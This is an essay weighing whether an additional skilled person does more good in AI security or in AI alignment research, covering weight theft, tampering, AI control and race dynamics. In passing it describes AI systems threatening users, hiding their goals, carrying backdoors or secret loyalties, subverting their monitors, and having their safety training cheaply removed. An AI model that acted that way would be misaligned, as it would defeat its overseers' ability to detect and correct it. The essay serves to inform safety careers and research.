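# AI security or AI alignment research: where an additional skilled person does more good

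## What is being compared, and what "at the margin" means

AI security and AI alignment research are technical fields that deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. People in AI security protect AI systems, their code and the computers they run on from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. People in AI alignment research try to make AI systems pursue the goals that developers and users intend, and to check whether the systems do. The skills overlap enough that some people could work in either field. For example, an engineer who has spent ten years securing cloud computers could join the security team of a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models, or she could retrain in machine learning and apply for alignment jobs. The question is which move would reduce the danger more, given the people already working in both fields.

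Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, gives applicants a version of this choice by running two four-month fellowships, one in AI safety, which is mostly alignment research, and one in AI security. In its notice for the security fellowship, Anthropic tells people to apply only to the one that suits their interests and background. Both pay a US stipend of $3,850 a week, and a cybersecurity background counts towards either. In September, USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, again advertised them as separate tracks, starting in January 2027.

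### What people in each field do

An alignment researcher mostly runs experiments on models. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists typical projects. One is to train a language model to get round the company's own safety techniques and measure how well it does so. Another is to test debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge spot errors it would otherwise miss. The team also builds "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate fault for researchers to study, and checks new models for worrying behaviour before release. Much of the output is papers and findings.

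These researchers want to prevent misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them, though nobody had designed it to make such threats.

Some people use "alignment" much more broadly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a usage in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users set. By that standard, anyone who makes a coding assistant more dependable does alignment research, and the field is very large. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying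 AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values". That definition is closer to what someone choosing a career needs, provided it also covers checking whether the AI has adopted the intended goals.

A security engineer at a frontier developer works on the systems around the model. Attackers mainly want the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has a copy can run it and retrain it. The duties in Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer*, an advertisement for a senior post, include designing the encryption that protects those weights, managing the credentials that programs use to prove their identity, and securing the software build process so that nobody can insert altered code. Anthropic asks for at least eight years of software engineering and deep security expertise. Another Anthropic advertisement describes people who watch for threats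 and lead the response to incidents, whether caused by outside attackers or insiders.

Security work also includes planning. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR means global catastrophic risk), written in 2019 by Zabel and Muehlhauser, then staff of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes security experts who work out which attackers are likely, what those attackers could do and which assets they would want most. The experts then decide which defences are worth the effort, put them in place and audit them.

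### Three things called "AI security"

In 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards national security and crime, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) recounts. Policy people now sometimes say "AI security" where they used to say "AI safety", a term that often takes in alignment. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, surveyed the field in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* and kept to the older definition, the protection of information systems against unauthorised use. Even so, Chaver found three different kinds of problem:

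- protecting AI systems and the computers that run them from human attackers, such as spies who want the weights
- containing AI systems that misbehave, so that a system acting on goals nobody intended can do little harm
- defending everyone else, including hospitals, power grids and ordinary software, against hackers who use AI

The choice between security and alignment mostly concerns protection and containment. Defending everyone else matters too, but Chaver judged that it already has the most mainstream awareness and resources. *AI security*, a 2026 review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly calls conventional cybersecurity work with AI tools useful but sets it aside. But Anthropic wants its security fellows to do this work, speeding up the use of AI to defend code and infrastructure, so choosing between the two fellowships is not quite the same as choosing between the two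 fields.

The review also includes verification, techniques that let one government or company confirm what another is running on its chips. Verification fits best under protection because it relies on cryptography and tamper-evident hardware, and the opponent is a person who wants to cheat.

Containment is harder to assign to either field. It means limiting what an AI system can reach, watching what it does and keeping the ability to stop it, on the assumption that the system may be misaligned. Researchers usually call this AI control. According to 80,000 Hours, a misaligned system could behave like a human attacker, but with wider access than any single employee and too quickly for people to step in.

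In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) classify AI problems by intent, with unintended harm under safety and deliberate harm under security. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage. But an enemy who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A misaligned AI system fits this classification badly. No person intended the harm, and Lin and colleagues list misaligned objectives under safety. But if the system conceals what it does, defences designed for accidents will fail against it, much as a checksum fails against an enemy.

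Organisations classify AI control differently. Anthropic includes it among its alignment team's topics. Chaver puts methods for safely using untrusted AI labour on a list of security problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate chapter on control. A researcher who designs containment methods could easily appear in counts of both alignment researchers and security people. Both fields would then look more crowded than they are, and an analyst could credit the same benefit to each.

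Containment should be counted only once, either on one side or in a category of its own. Chaver sorts work by method, counting work that relies on information security techniques as security and excluding work that needs heavy machine learning research, such as interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). Chaver acknowledges that the two overlap.

### Average and marginal value

The value of one more person is the difference that person makes, given everyone already working in the field. Economists call this marginal value, and it can differ greatly from average value. *Thinking at the Margin*, an introductory page on effectivealtruism.org, illustrates this with water and diamonds. Everyone would die without water, so its average value is very high. But people in rich countries have so much of it that nobody there would trade a twenty-carat diamond for another gallon.

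Suppose a town expects floods to cause 100 units of damage a year and fires to cause 20. Four people work on floods. The first mended the worst gap in the river wall and prevents 40 units of damage, the next prevents 20, the next 10 and the last 5. Together they prevent 75, or almost 19 each on average. A fifth person would find only small leaks to mend and might prevent 2 or 3. Nobody works on fires, and the first person to do so would prevent 8.

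The newcomer does roughly three times as much good on fires. Floods remain the more important problem even after the four have done their work, with 25 units of damage left against 20 from fires. So the more important problem need not be the more pressing one at the margin. Likewise, someone who thinks misalignment is a greater danger than stolen weights could still send the next engineer to a security team, and someone who fears theft more could still conclude that alignment research needs the next person.

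This kind of conclusion holds only for the next person or the next few. *EAs forgot what “marginal” means* (EAs are effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) stresses that marginal reasoning takes the current workers as given, and that its answer is close to the opposite of "best for everyone to do". If all four flood workers left for the fire brigade, the river wall would decay, and each new firefighter would probably prevent less damage than the one before.

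### Importance, tractability, neglectedness and replaceability

People who compare causes usually split marginal value into importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the first two scale and solvability. Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem would go away if the effort on it doubled. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives now.

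Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves less for those who come later. 80,000 Hours considers these diminishing returns the norm, but says very small fields might be an exception, because an early arrival can make the others more useful. A field may also be neglected because its problem is very hard, in which case even the first person to join might achieve nothing. For example, ageing causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists believe the problem is extremely hard.

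One of the framework's warnings is that a narrowly defined problem can look more pressing than the broad field it belongs to. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health. Comparing "protecting model weights" with "alignment research" as a whole favors security in the same way. A fair comparison is between the two whole fields, or between the best openings in each.

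The other warning is that some work helps a field without being aimed at it. Commercial security firms develop methods that frontier developers can use, although few of those firms have AI catastrophes in mind. Product teams that make chatbots follow instructions may also help alignment a little. People using the framework usually count only deliberate effort when judging neglectedness, then lower their estimate of tractability because others will already have tried many of the promising ideas.

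Replaceability is about a job rather than a field. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) uses the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the post and saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's own contribution is smaller than 100 lives. It is hard to say how much smaller, because the employer might have found nobody, or somebody much worse, and the runner-up may also do good elsewhere.

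For the engineer weighing a security post, this means asking what the developer would do without her. If a nearly equal candidate is available, she contributes the difference between the two, plus whatever the other candidate goes on to do. The field gains a person only if that candidate finds another job in it. If the post would otherwise stay vacant, the whole contribution is hers. Vacancies can last. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time information security expert in February 2018 and still had none when Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote the following year. The same questions apply to the alignment post she might take instead, and to the job she would leave. 80,000 Hours apologised in 2015 for making replaceability sound simpler and more important than it is, partly because the idea may have put people off valuable jobs.

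### How the question arose

The question took its current form in 2019, when Zabel and Muehlhauser urged people worried about global catastrophes to consider security careers, chiefly because they expected states and others to try to steal advanced AI. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. In May 2022 another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, took up the subject again. Jarrah Bloomfield's review of information security careers for 80,000 Hours appeared on the forum in January 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* ranked the field among the highest-impact paths the charity had researched. At that stage the advice covered biological research as well as AI. The 2026 review from 80,000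 Hours covers only AI and treats containing misaligned systems as a full part of the work. It recommends the path to people who have security experience or can build it quickly.

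## The case that security is at least as pressing

People who put security first argue that alignment work achieves little if someone can steal the model or tamper with it, and that a security engineer can start working on this problem with existing methods. They rarely claim that alignment matters less.

### Theft, races and time

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and others to put more money and skill into stealing AI as it became more capable. If security teams fail to stop them, a malicious or careless group could be the first to use a very powerful system by stealing it. Theft would also worsen races between developers, leaving less time for alignment research and testing.

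They added in a footnote that security matters even to a developer with a comfortable lead. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals and wants to spend four of those months testing a new model before using it. If the company trusts its security, it can finish the tests and still be two months ahead. If it expects spies to copy the model in the first week, testing means delaying its own use for four months while the thief uses the model. The leaders of a secure company would be more willing to run long tests, so its security engineers would have given its alignment researchers more time.

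Spying can also make a race less intense, because a government that learns its rival is far behind has less reason to cut corners on safety. But a spy can learn how advanced a project is without copying the model's weights, so protecting them doesn't necessarily remove this benefit.

In 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim argued that a safe path to human-level AI would take an extraordinary security effort. Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) explains why an ordinary effort would fall short. A frontier developer relies on staff laptops, office software, cloud servers, chips and other people's code, and an attacker can get in through the weakest of these. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter, but Chinese hackers got many of the plans by breaking into less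 secure contractors and using that access to reach others. Attackers don't have to be states. Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish thought was not far from a bunch of teenagers, tricked its way into the chip designer Nvidia and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords.

80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) includes an earlier interview with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky had sketched many ways the arrival of powerful AI could go well, and in nearly all of them nobody with bad intentions stole the model weights. This held whether the main danger was misalignment, weapons or something more exotic. If governments licensed the training of frontier models, he would make security the condition for a license.

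Stealing a model's weights also lets a thief avoid the cost of training the model and pay only to run it. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* gives training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from an earlier generation of models. Running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

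Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which a large state would happily pay. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often go wrong. A few failed attempts could delay the thief by months, and by then the developer might have a better system. A state might also hold back if its victim could catch it and retaliate. Security can therefore do some good even if it can't make theft impossible. But the extra months are worth little unless somebody uses them well, which for Zabel and Muehlhauser meant doing alignment research and testing.

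### Does theft undo alignment work?

A stronger argument holds that alignment work depends on security. Ladish's talk has the fullest version, which comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers make a model safe by training it well and by running it carefully.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model and run it carelessly.
3. People willing to steal a powerful model will probably do so.
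4. Without better security, such people will get hold of a dangerous model.

Therefore, without better security, alignment work will not prevent the harm that a stolen model can do.

The second premise has experimental support. Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. The model was weak by today's standards, but retraining a model costs far less than training one from scratch, and whoever holds the weights needs no one's permission to do it.

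Ladish bases the third premise on a selection effect. Someone who steals a model under pressure to catch up is unlikely to be the most careful person in the field, but many alignment plans depend on the model's user being careful. For example, OpenAI's plan at the time was to have human-level AI do alignment research, and a thief could use the same AI to build a stronger model instead.

The conclusion is narrower than it first appears. After a theft, the developer still has its own unaltered model, and everyone can still use the published alignment research. Most thieves also want a model that follows their orders, so they have their own reasons to use alignment methods. They would remove the model's unwillingness to help with, say, a weapon, so the main danger from a stolen model is deliberate misuse. Theft adds to the danger of misalignment when the thief is careless or in a hurry, as Ladish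 expects, or when the theft makes everyone else hurry.

The unaltered model could even help limit the damage. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggests that responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones, because the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. This is reassuring if the thief is a gang with a few chips, but much less so if it is a state with its own data centres.

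Tampering fits the dependence argument better than theft, because it damages the model that everyone relies on. Dave Banerjee, writing for the think tank IAPS, uses the term AI integrity to mean freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could affect how a system behaves. An attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour, by adding altered examples to the training data. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) discusses models that secretly advance the interests of one person, company or state. Researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download, and auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs can miss them.

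If someone trains a hidden loyalty into a frontier model, good alignment work at the same company may achieve nothing. Security engineers can do only part of the work of preventing this, by controlling who can access the training data and code and by recording every change. Finding a loyalty that is already in a model is closer to alignment research, because it means checking what goals the model has learned.

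### Necessary, or worth most now?

If all four premises are true, the world needs some security work, but it doesn't follow that the next person should do it. Alignment is just as necessary, since a misaligned model is dangerous even if nobody can steal it.

Suppose a good outcome requires both that developers succeed in aligning a powerful model, with probability A, and that nobody steals or alters it, with probability S. If the two are independent, the chance of a good outcome is A × S. With invented values of 80% for A and 50% for S, that chance is 40%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.8 of a point to it, while raising A by one point adds 0.5. Improving security by a point therefore helps more in this example, because S is lower than A. If the values were reversed, improving alignment by a point would help more. Where an additional person does more good also depends on how much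 that person can raise A or S, which the dependence argument does not cover.

The case for an additional security specialist has also changed since people first made it. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for about 3 to 15 security experts focused on global catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. When Ladish and Heim wrote in 2022, Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part time. By February 2024, according to Ladish, it had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double. The argument for adding a third person to that team was overwhelming, but it may be weak by the time the team has about a hundred.

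Karnofsky now doubts that extra security effort does the most good when it goes to protecting weights. In the July 2025 interview, he asks listeners to imagine ten companies with similarly capable models. If one makes its weights impossible to steal, a thief will target another, so the world is hardly any safer until all ten have done the same. Even if thieves don't pick the easiest target, one company can do little alone. If each of the ten has an independent 90% chance of keeping its weights, the chance that all ten succeed is 35%, and perfect security at one company raises that to only 39%.

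Protection from tampering is different because each company that protects itself helps, whatever the others do. If an attacker has sabotaged seven of the ten companies, the remaining three still supply models that people can trust, and customers can switch to them. Karnofsky also counts AIs as possible attackers, since an AI that helps build its successors could plant backdoors in them.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account of Anthropic's new safety policy, Karnofsky takes responsibility for having stressed weight theft in the past. He still calls protection from it extremely important, but he no longer finds it obvious that it should come first. He worries that Anthropic's focus on a few measures for protecting weights led it to neglect many small, dull improvements that would help against all kinds of attack. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, and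 his new view spares the company a very expensive goal. However, anyone can check the point about ten similar companies against the state of the industry.

The point is weakest when one company is clearly ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Mythos, which had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company worked with a few partners to repair such flaws and released a public version eight weeks later. During such a period, a thief cannot get an equally good model elsewhere unless a rival secretly has one, so protecting a single company for a few months could matter a great deal.

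Some security work helps all ten companies at once. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage calls for publicly funded research and for open-source designs that let staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. If such a design makes good security cheaper for every developer, Karnofsky's objection mostly doesn't apply to the person who builds it, though it still applies to an engineer who does the same job inside one company.

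### Chaver's comparison with other safety work

Chaver makes the most direct comparison between security and the rest of technical AI safety. The shortlist has five problems:

- keeping weights and algorithms secret and unaltered
- controlling who may use a model, and for what
- verifying what chips are doing
- getting useful work out of AI systems that nobody fully trusts
- preventing and detecting rogue deployments, in which an AI runs outside its developer's control

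Chaver's main argument is that few people work on these five problems, though hand-picked problems will naturally look more neglected than a whole field. The shortage is more likely to last for some of them than for others. Companies have commercial reasons to guard model weights, which are valuable property. Ladish thinks this might lead to enough security to stop criminals and perhaps weaker states, though not the most capable ones. By contrast, Chaver considers it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community will work on securing computers against rogue AI.

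One of Chaver's three other reasons to choose security is that the problems are well defined and capable people have already developed many of the techniques, so a newcomer can make concrete progress. Ladish agrees that security, unlike alignment, needs no new fundamental science. Many phones, for example, contain a separate security chip that stays protected even if an attacker takes over the rest of the phone, and engineers could build something similar to guard model weights in data centres.

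Limits on outgoing data are another example. Brundage points out that a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes and that hardly anyone, even among researchers, needs to handle the weights directly. A developer can therefore cap how much data leaves its network. A thief who could smuggle out one megabyte a second unnoticed would need 23 days to take two terabytes, which gives defenders time to spot the leak. Anthropic has put effort into such limits, and Karnofsky considers them a reasonable bet.

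Small groups have also changed what companies do. Chaver gives two examples. The research organisation RAND published a report on securing model weights, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up in their safety policies. IAPS proposed a way to verify where chips are, which Nvidia later developed into a feature. These are good signs that the work can have influence, although a company can adopt a standard long before meeting it.

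The best reply is that alignment research has become more concrete too. By July 2025, Karnofsky was describing a field full of well-scoped projects in which people can tell whether they have solved the problem. For example, researchers can deliberately train a deceptive model and see whether a proposed test exposes it. Some security methods are also less ready than they sound. Brundage wrote in 2025 that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip works on it, could not yet handle models as large as the ones companies use. Clear goals can also mislead in security, because an engineer can confirm that one way in is shut and still leave another open to an attacker.

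Chaver also argues that the shortlist matters most if AI becomes dangerous before anyone has solved alignment. The shortlist would then serve as insurance, because a developer can still contain an AI without having got its goals right.

But insurance of this kind only provides time, and how useful that time is depends on alignment researchers. In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, fairly simple measures keep roughly human-level AI under control, and then, within months, those systems do the equivalent of millions of years of human work, much of it on alignment. If nobody is ready to direct and check that work, containment postpones the problem without solving it. The insurance argument also fits containment much better than protection from theft. A well-aligned model is more useful to a thief than an unreliable one, so guarding the weights may matter even more if alignment succeeds.

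Chaver's last reason is that security depends less than alignment research on how AI works. Interpretability methods built for today's language models might be useless for a different kind of AI, but any AI would still run on computers, and defenders could still control access to those computers and watch the traffic between them.

80,000 Hours' 2026 review, however, lists the speed at which AI changes as a drawback of the career, because security work will not always stay useful for long. A principle such as giving each person as little access as possible can still outlast many of the tools that enforce it. The limits on outgoing data, for example, depend on the size of AI models. In 2022 Nova DasSarma, then in charge of Anthropic's computer systems, told 80,000 Hours that a model worth millions could fit into a couple of gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, a thief could have taken two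 gigabytes in 33 minutes. The defence became practical because models grew, and it would weaken again if developers learned to make dangerous models much smaller.

### How many disasters begin with a security failure?

The 2026 review makes the broader claim that most of the worst outcomes from AI stem from security failures. It gives four examples. A rogue state steals weights and uses them for cyberattacks. Terrorists jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its rules) and use it to design a virus. An AI quietly subverts the systems that monitor it. A major power trains a model in secret and sets off an arms race.

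Only the theft is a security failure in the ordinary sense. Jailbreaks usually work through the wording of a request, and one of the main defences is a classifier, a separate AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's progress on this came from the researchers who developed its classifiers and from people across the company who built them into its products. A network security specialist would have little to add to the research, but could help control who gets access to the most dangerous abilities. The secret training run starts when a government decides to race or to cheat. Verification could expose the run, but that helps most when there is an agreement to enforce.

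When an AI subverts its monitoring, both alignment and containment have failed, so either field can cite the failure as a reason for more work. The failure does not by itself show whether an additional person would do more good in alignment or in security.

The review's wide definition makes sense as an invitation to security professionals, who can help with parts of all four problems. But it is too wide for comparing the two fields, because it counts nearly every disaster that a security measure might have interrupted as a security problem. Chaver's narrower definition is fairer. It includes the theft and the secret training run, assigns most jailbreak research to machine learning, and includes the misaligned AI only to the extent that someone can contain it without changing its goals.

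## The case that alignment research should come first

Chaver wants more people to work in security but lists objections to that advice and calls them all reasonable. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could get past any protection people put in place, so only its goals would matter. Security might also fail because it is expensive or because staff are easy to manipulate. Even if it succeeded, it might do harm by concentrating power or provoking an attack. People who put alignment first can add that a perfectly guarded model may still act against its owner, and that companies will pay to protect their property even if nobody takes a security job out of concern for the world.

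### A guarded model can still harm its owner

Protecting a model from theft does nothing to correct its goals. If those goals are harmful, the model could do damage while its own developer is using it, because it has access to the company's code and the staff trust it. This danger grows as the developer trusts the model with more.

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo describes how a catastrophic alignment failure could arise inside a very secure company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best human at every mental task. Developers can repair most alignment failures once they notice them. But a system with the wrong goals may try to keep people from noticing, and if it is also more capable than its makers, one such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely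 automated development to produce at least a few such failures. He compares AI with rocketry, where new rockets still blow up even though engineers have the laws of physics and detailed simulations. Those engineers can find the mistake and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws to predict which goals a training run will produce, and they may not get a second try if a system hides its goals.

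Alignment research could also prevent a misaligned AI from becoming an opponent in the first place. That happens only because the AI's training went wrong, so with a reliable training method, the developer would not have to defend against it. Security cannot remove an opponent in this way, because spies will want valuable models however good the defences are.

This argument shows that alignment research is necessary, but it doesn't show that the next person should choose it over security work. The argument that theft undoes alignment work has the same weakness, since it shows only that security is necessary. Containment also gives security workers a partial answer to the argument for alignment.

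### Does security only buy time?

The objection about superintelligence counts against containment much more than against protection from human thieves. Even if no defence could contain a superintelligent AI, a company would still want to keep spies away from the weaker models it has today. Containment might also only need to work until researchers know how to align the next models.

Suppose containment will hold for 18 months, and alignment researchers need another 12 to 36 months to find a reliable method, with every length of time in that range equally likely. They have a 25% chance of finishing in time. If security engineers make containment last two months longer, the chance rises to about 33%. If additional researchers speed up the alignment work by 10%, it rises to almost the same level, 32.5%. So in this invented case, the fact that security only gives researchers more time is not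 an objection to it.

The case changes if a reliable alignment method is ten years away. Then neither two more months of containment nor a 10% speed-up in research would achieve anything. Someone who thinks alignment is that hard should doubt both careers as usually described, and might look for ways to gain years instead, such as an international agreement. Verification is the security work that would help most with that.

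The objection about staff is harder to answer, because an attacker who can bribe or persuade an employee does not need to break the encryption. Ladish largely agrees in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Network defences are useless if someone can walk into a data centre and leave with the hard drives, and hiring laws limit how closely a company can screen applicants. Ladish concludes that governments must help, since they can vet people, catch spies and post armed guards. With that help the problem is still solvable, but an engineer inside a company can fix only part of it.

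### What companies will pay for anyway

An engineer who joins a security team to reduce the dangers of AI may do work that the company would have paid someone else to do, because model weights are valuable property and frontier developers can afford good staff. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), sets out this argument and notes that several leading companies have published security commitments. A company has less reason to solve alignment fully, because it can sell a model that behaves well enough. If that is right, alignment depends more than security does on people who care about the problem for its own sake.

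However, a company has reason to buy a security measure only if it saves the company more than it costs. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a $300 million measure would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. On average, the measure would save the developer $200 million, which is less than it costs, but it would save the world as a whole $5.2 billion.

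The developer may not bear even its own share of the loss. Brundage points out that the public might never hear of a hack, in which case the company's finances and reputation would not suffer. But strong security would slow its research and product development. Ladish guesses that defending against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not.

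Other industries have had similar trouble. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American sets of security rules and found that the bodies behind them had not expected market forces alone to produce enough protection. Payment companies wrote their own rules after widespread card fraud, because one careless member could endanger the whole network. Electricity companies started with voluntary standards, but some did not fully follow them. Congress provided for binding ones in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. The rules for chemical plants addressed the risk that an attack could hurt people nearby far more than the plant's owner. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk plant.

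These cases cannot show how often markets provide enough security, because the researchers chose industries where somebody had already decided that markets don't. The cases are more useful for showing where to expect a shortfall. Theft of a dangerous model is more like the attack on a chemical plant than like card fraud, because most of the victims might have no connection with the company.

Someone who takes a security job for altruistic reasons therefore adds most by defending against states or containing the company's own AI. The best job might even be at a regulator. The US office that enforces security rules for health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, even though breaches were rising sharply.

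Commercial pressure also leads developers to fund some alignment work. Customers dislike a chatbot that ignores their instructions, so developers fix such faults. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), add that competing developers have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. But customers can reward a safer model only if they can tell it is safer. They can't see the concealed failures that worry Kokotajlo, and a company's leaders may not see them either.

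The commercial argument therefore favours research on concealed misalignment over routine work protecting a company's property. It helps much less in choosing between that research and defence against states, because companies have too little reason to pay for either.

### Security, races and attacks

Effective security could also make the world more dangerous. The short post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that better security could give states more reason to race. If a rival can easily steal the winner's model, nobody stays ahead for long, so winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Better security raises both stakes. The post presents this as a plausible effect and doesn't claim that security is harmful overall.

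In *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Jordan applies similar reasoning to investors. If anyone could steal any model, hardly anyone would pay to train one. But Jordan found it puzzling that OpenAI had still raised $40 billion when states could almost certainly steal models from the leading companies. Perhaps investors don't expect a spy agency with a copied model to compete for the companies' customers. In that case, slightly better security would hardly change how much they invest, but it could matter more to governments, which care about military advantage.

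Forethought reaches the opposite conclusion about races, applying to countries much the same reasoning that Zabel and Muehlhauser apply to companies. It argues that the United States can more easily slow down if China can't steal its models. Both effects could be real. The higher stakes probably matter more when rivals are level, and the safer lead probably matters more when one of them is well ahead. Security that conceals everything also removes the calming effect spying can have on a race and stops rivals from checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement.

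A state that can neither steal nor sabotage a rival's model might resort to force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If those rivals relied on hacking, their mildest option, good security would leave them to choose between letting the leader win and attacking physically.

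*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, examines what would push a state towards such an attack. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, highlights its finding in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever develops advanced AI first. Those gains last longer when security prevents others from copying the model. Clark also sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become could raise the risk of war, but keeping that information from officials seems crazy to most people.

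Protection can also discourage an attack. In 2026 RAND published a proposal called AGI Rideout, which would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A state has less to gain from bombing data centres if the industry has spare capacity and sites spread over the country, because it can carry on without the ones that are hit. Heavy secrecy around one decisive project, however, is more likely to cause the fear that leads to an attack.

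### Concentrated power and secrecy

Good security is easier when fewer companies develop AI. Each developer gives attackers another place to break in, and Ladish expects some to remain weaker than others even if the law holds them all to one standard. He sees this as a strong argument for centralisation and suggests a partnership between government and industry, possibly with partial nationalisation. He also worries about a government having exclusive control over such a powerful technology, and wants ways to hold the government to account.

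Forethought considers an extreme case in which a single project builds AGI for the whole West. The project would have more money and fewer separate systems to defend. But rivals would try harder to break in, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. It would also hold enormous power. Its leaders could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to them and use it in a coup, because no competitor would be skilled enough to expose them.

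Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from misalignment below 10%, and they accept that their conclusion could reverse if the risks from AI takeover or the spread of dangerous technology were larger.

Security can improve without centralising AI development in a single project. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could protect several projects or require them to protect themselves, and they favour research that makes strong protection cheaper. An engineer who works on that makes centralisation less necessary. Very strict rules could increase centralisation, because large companies could afford to follow them and small ones might be unable to, as Mitch and colleagues warn.

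Some security measures also restrain the people in charge. If no employee can alter a model alone and without leaving a record, a chief executive will also find it harder to do so. Defences against outside thieves don't restrain the people who control a model, since they don't need to steal it.

Secrecy can harm alignment research. Kokotajlo predicts that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for aligning those systems, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would bring in few outside experts because each one might leak, so most outsiders who could find a fault in the model would never see it. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that this small group believes is aligned.

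Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out what is happening anyway. The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though officials kept it secret from Congress.

Under Kokotajlo's proposal, the company would keep its model weights secure but give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it uses internally. It would also publish its reasons for believing the models are safe, so that others could criticise them. Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models and the safety arguments. The range is a guess, but even its lower end is far more than one additional employee could contribute. The company would also need good security engineers, because it can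 admit so many researchers only if none of them can take the weights.

### Harm from alignment research

Alignment research can make AI more powerful as well as safer. Researchers interested in alignment helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety research at frontier developers often does more harm than good. Methods for inspecting and aligning models can help companies turn them into products, and a study of a dangerous ability can inspire someone to build it. A company under competitive pressure can also move its safety researchers to other work and dismiss them if they refuse.

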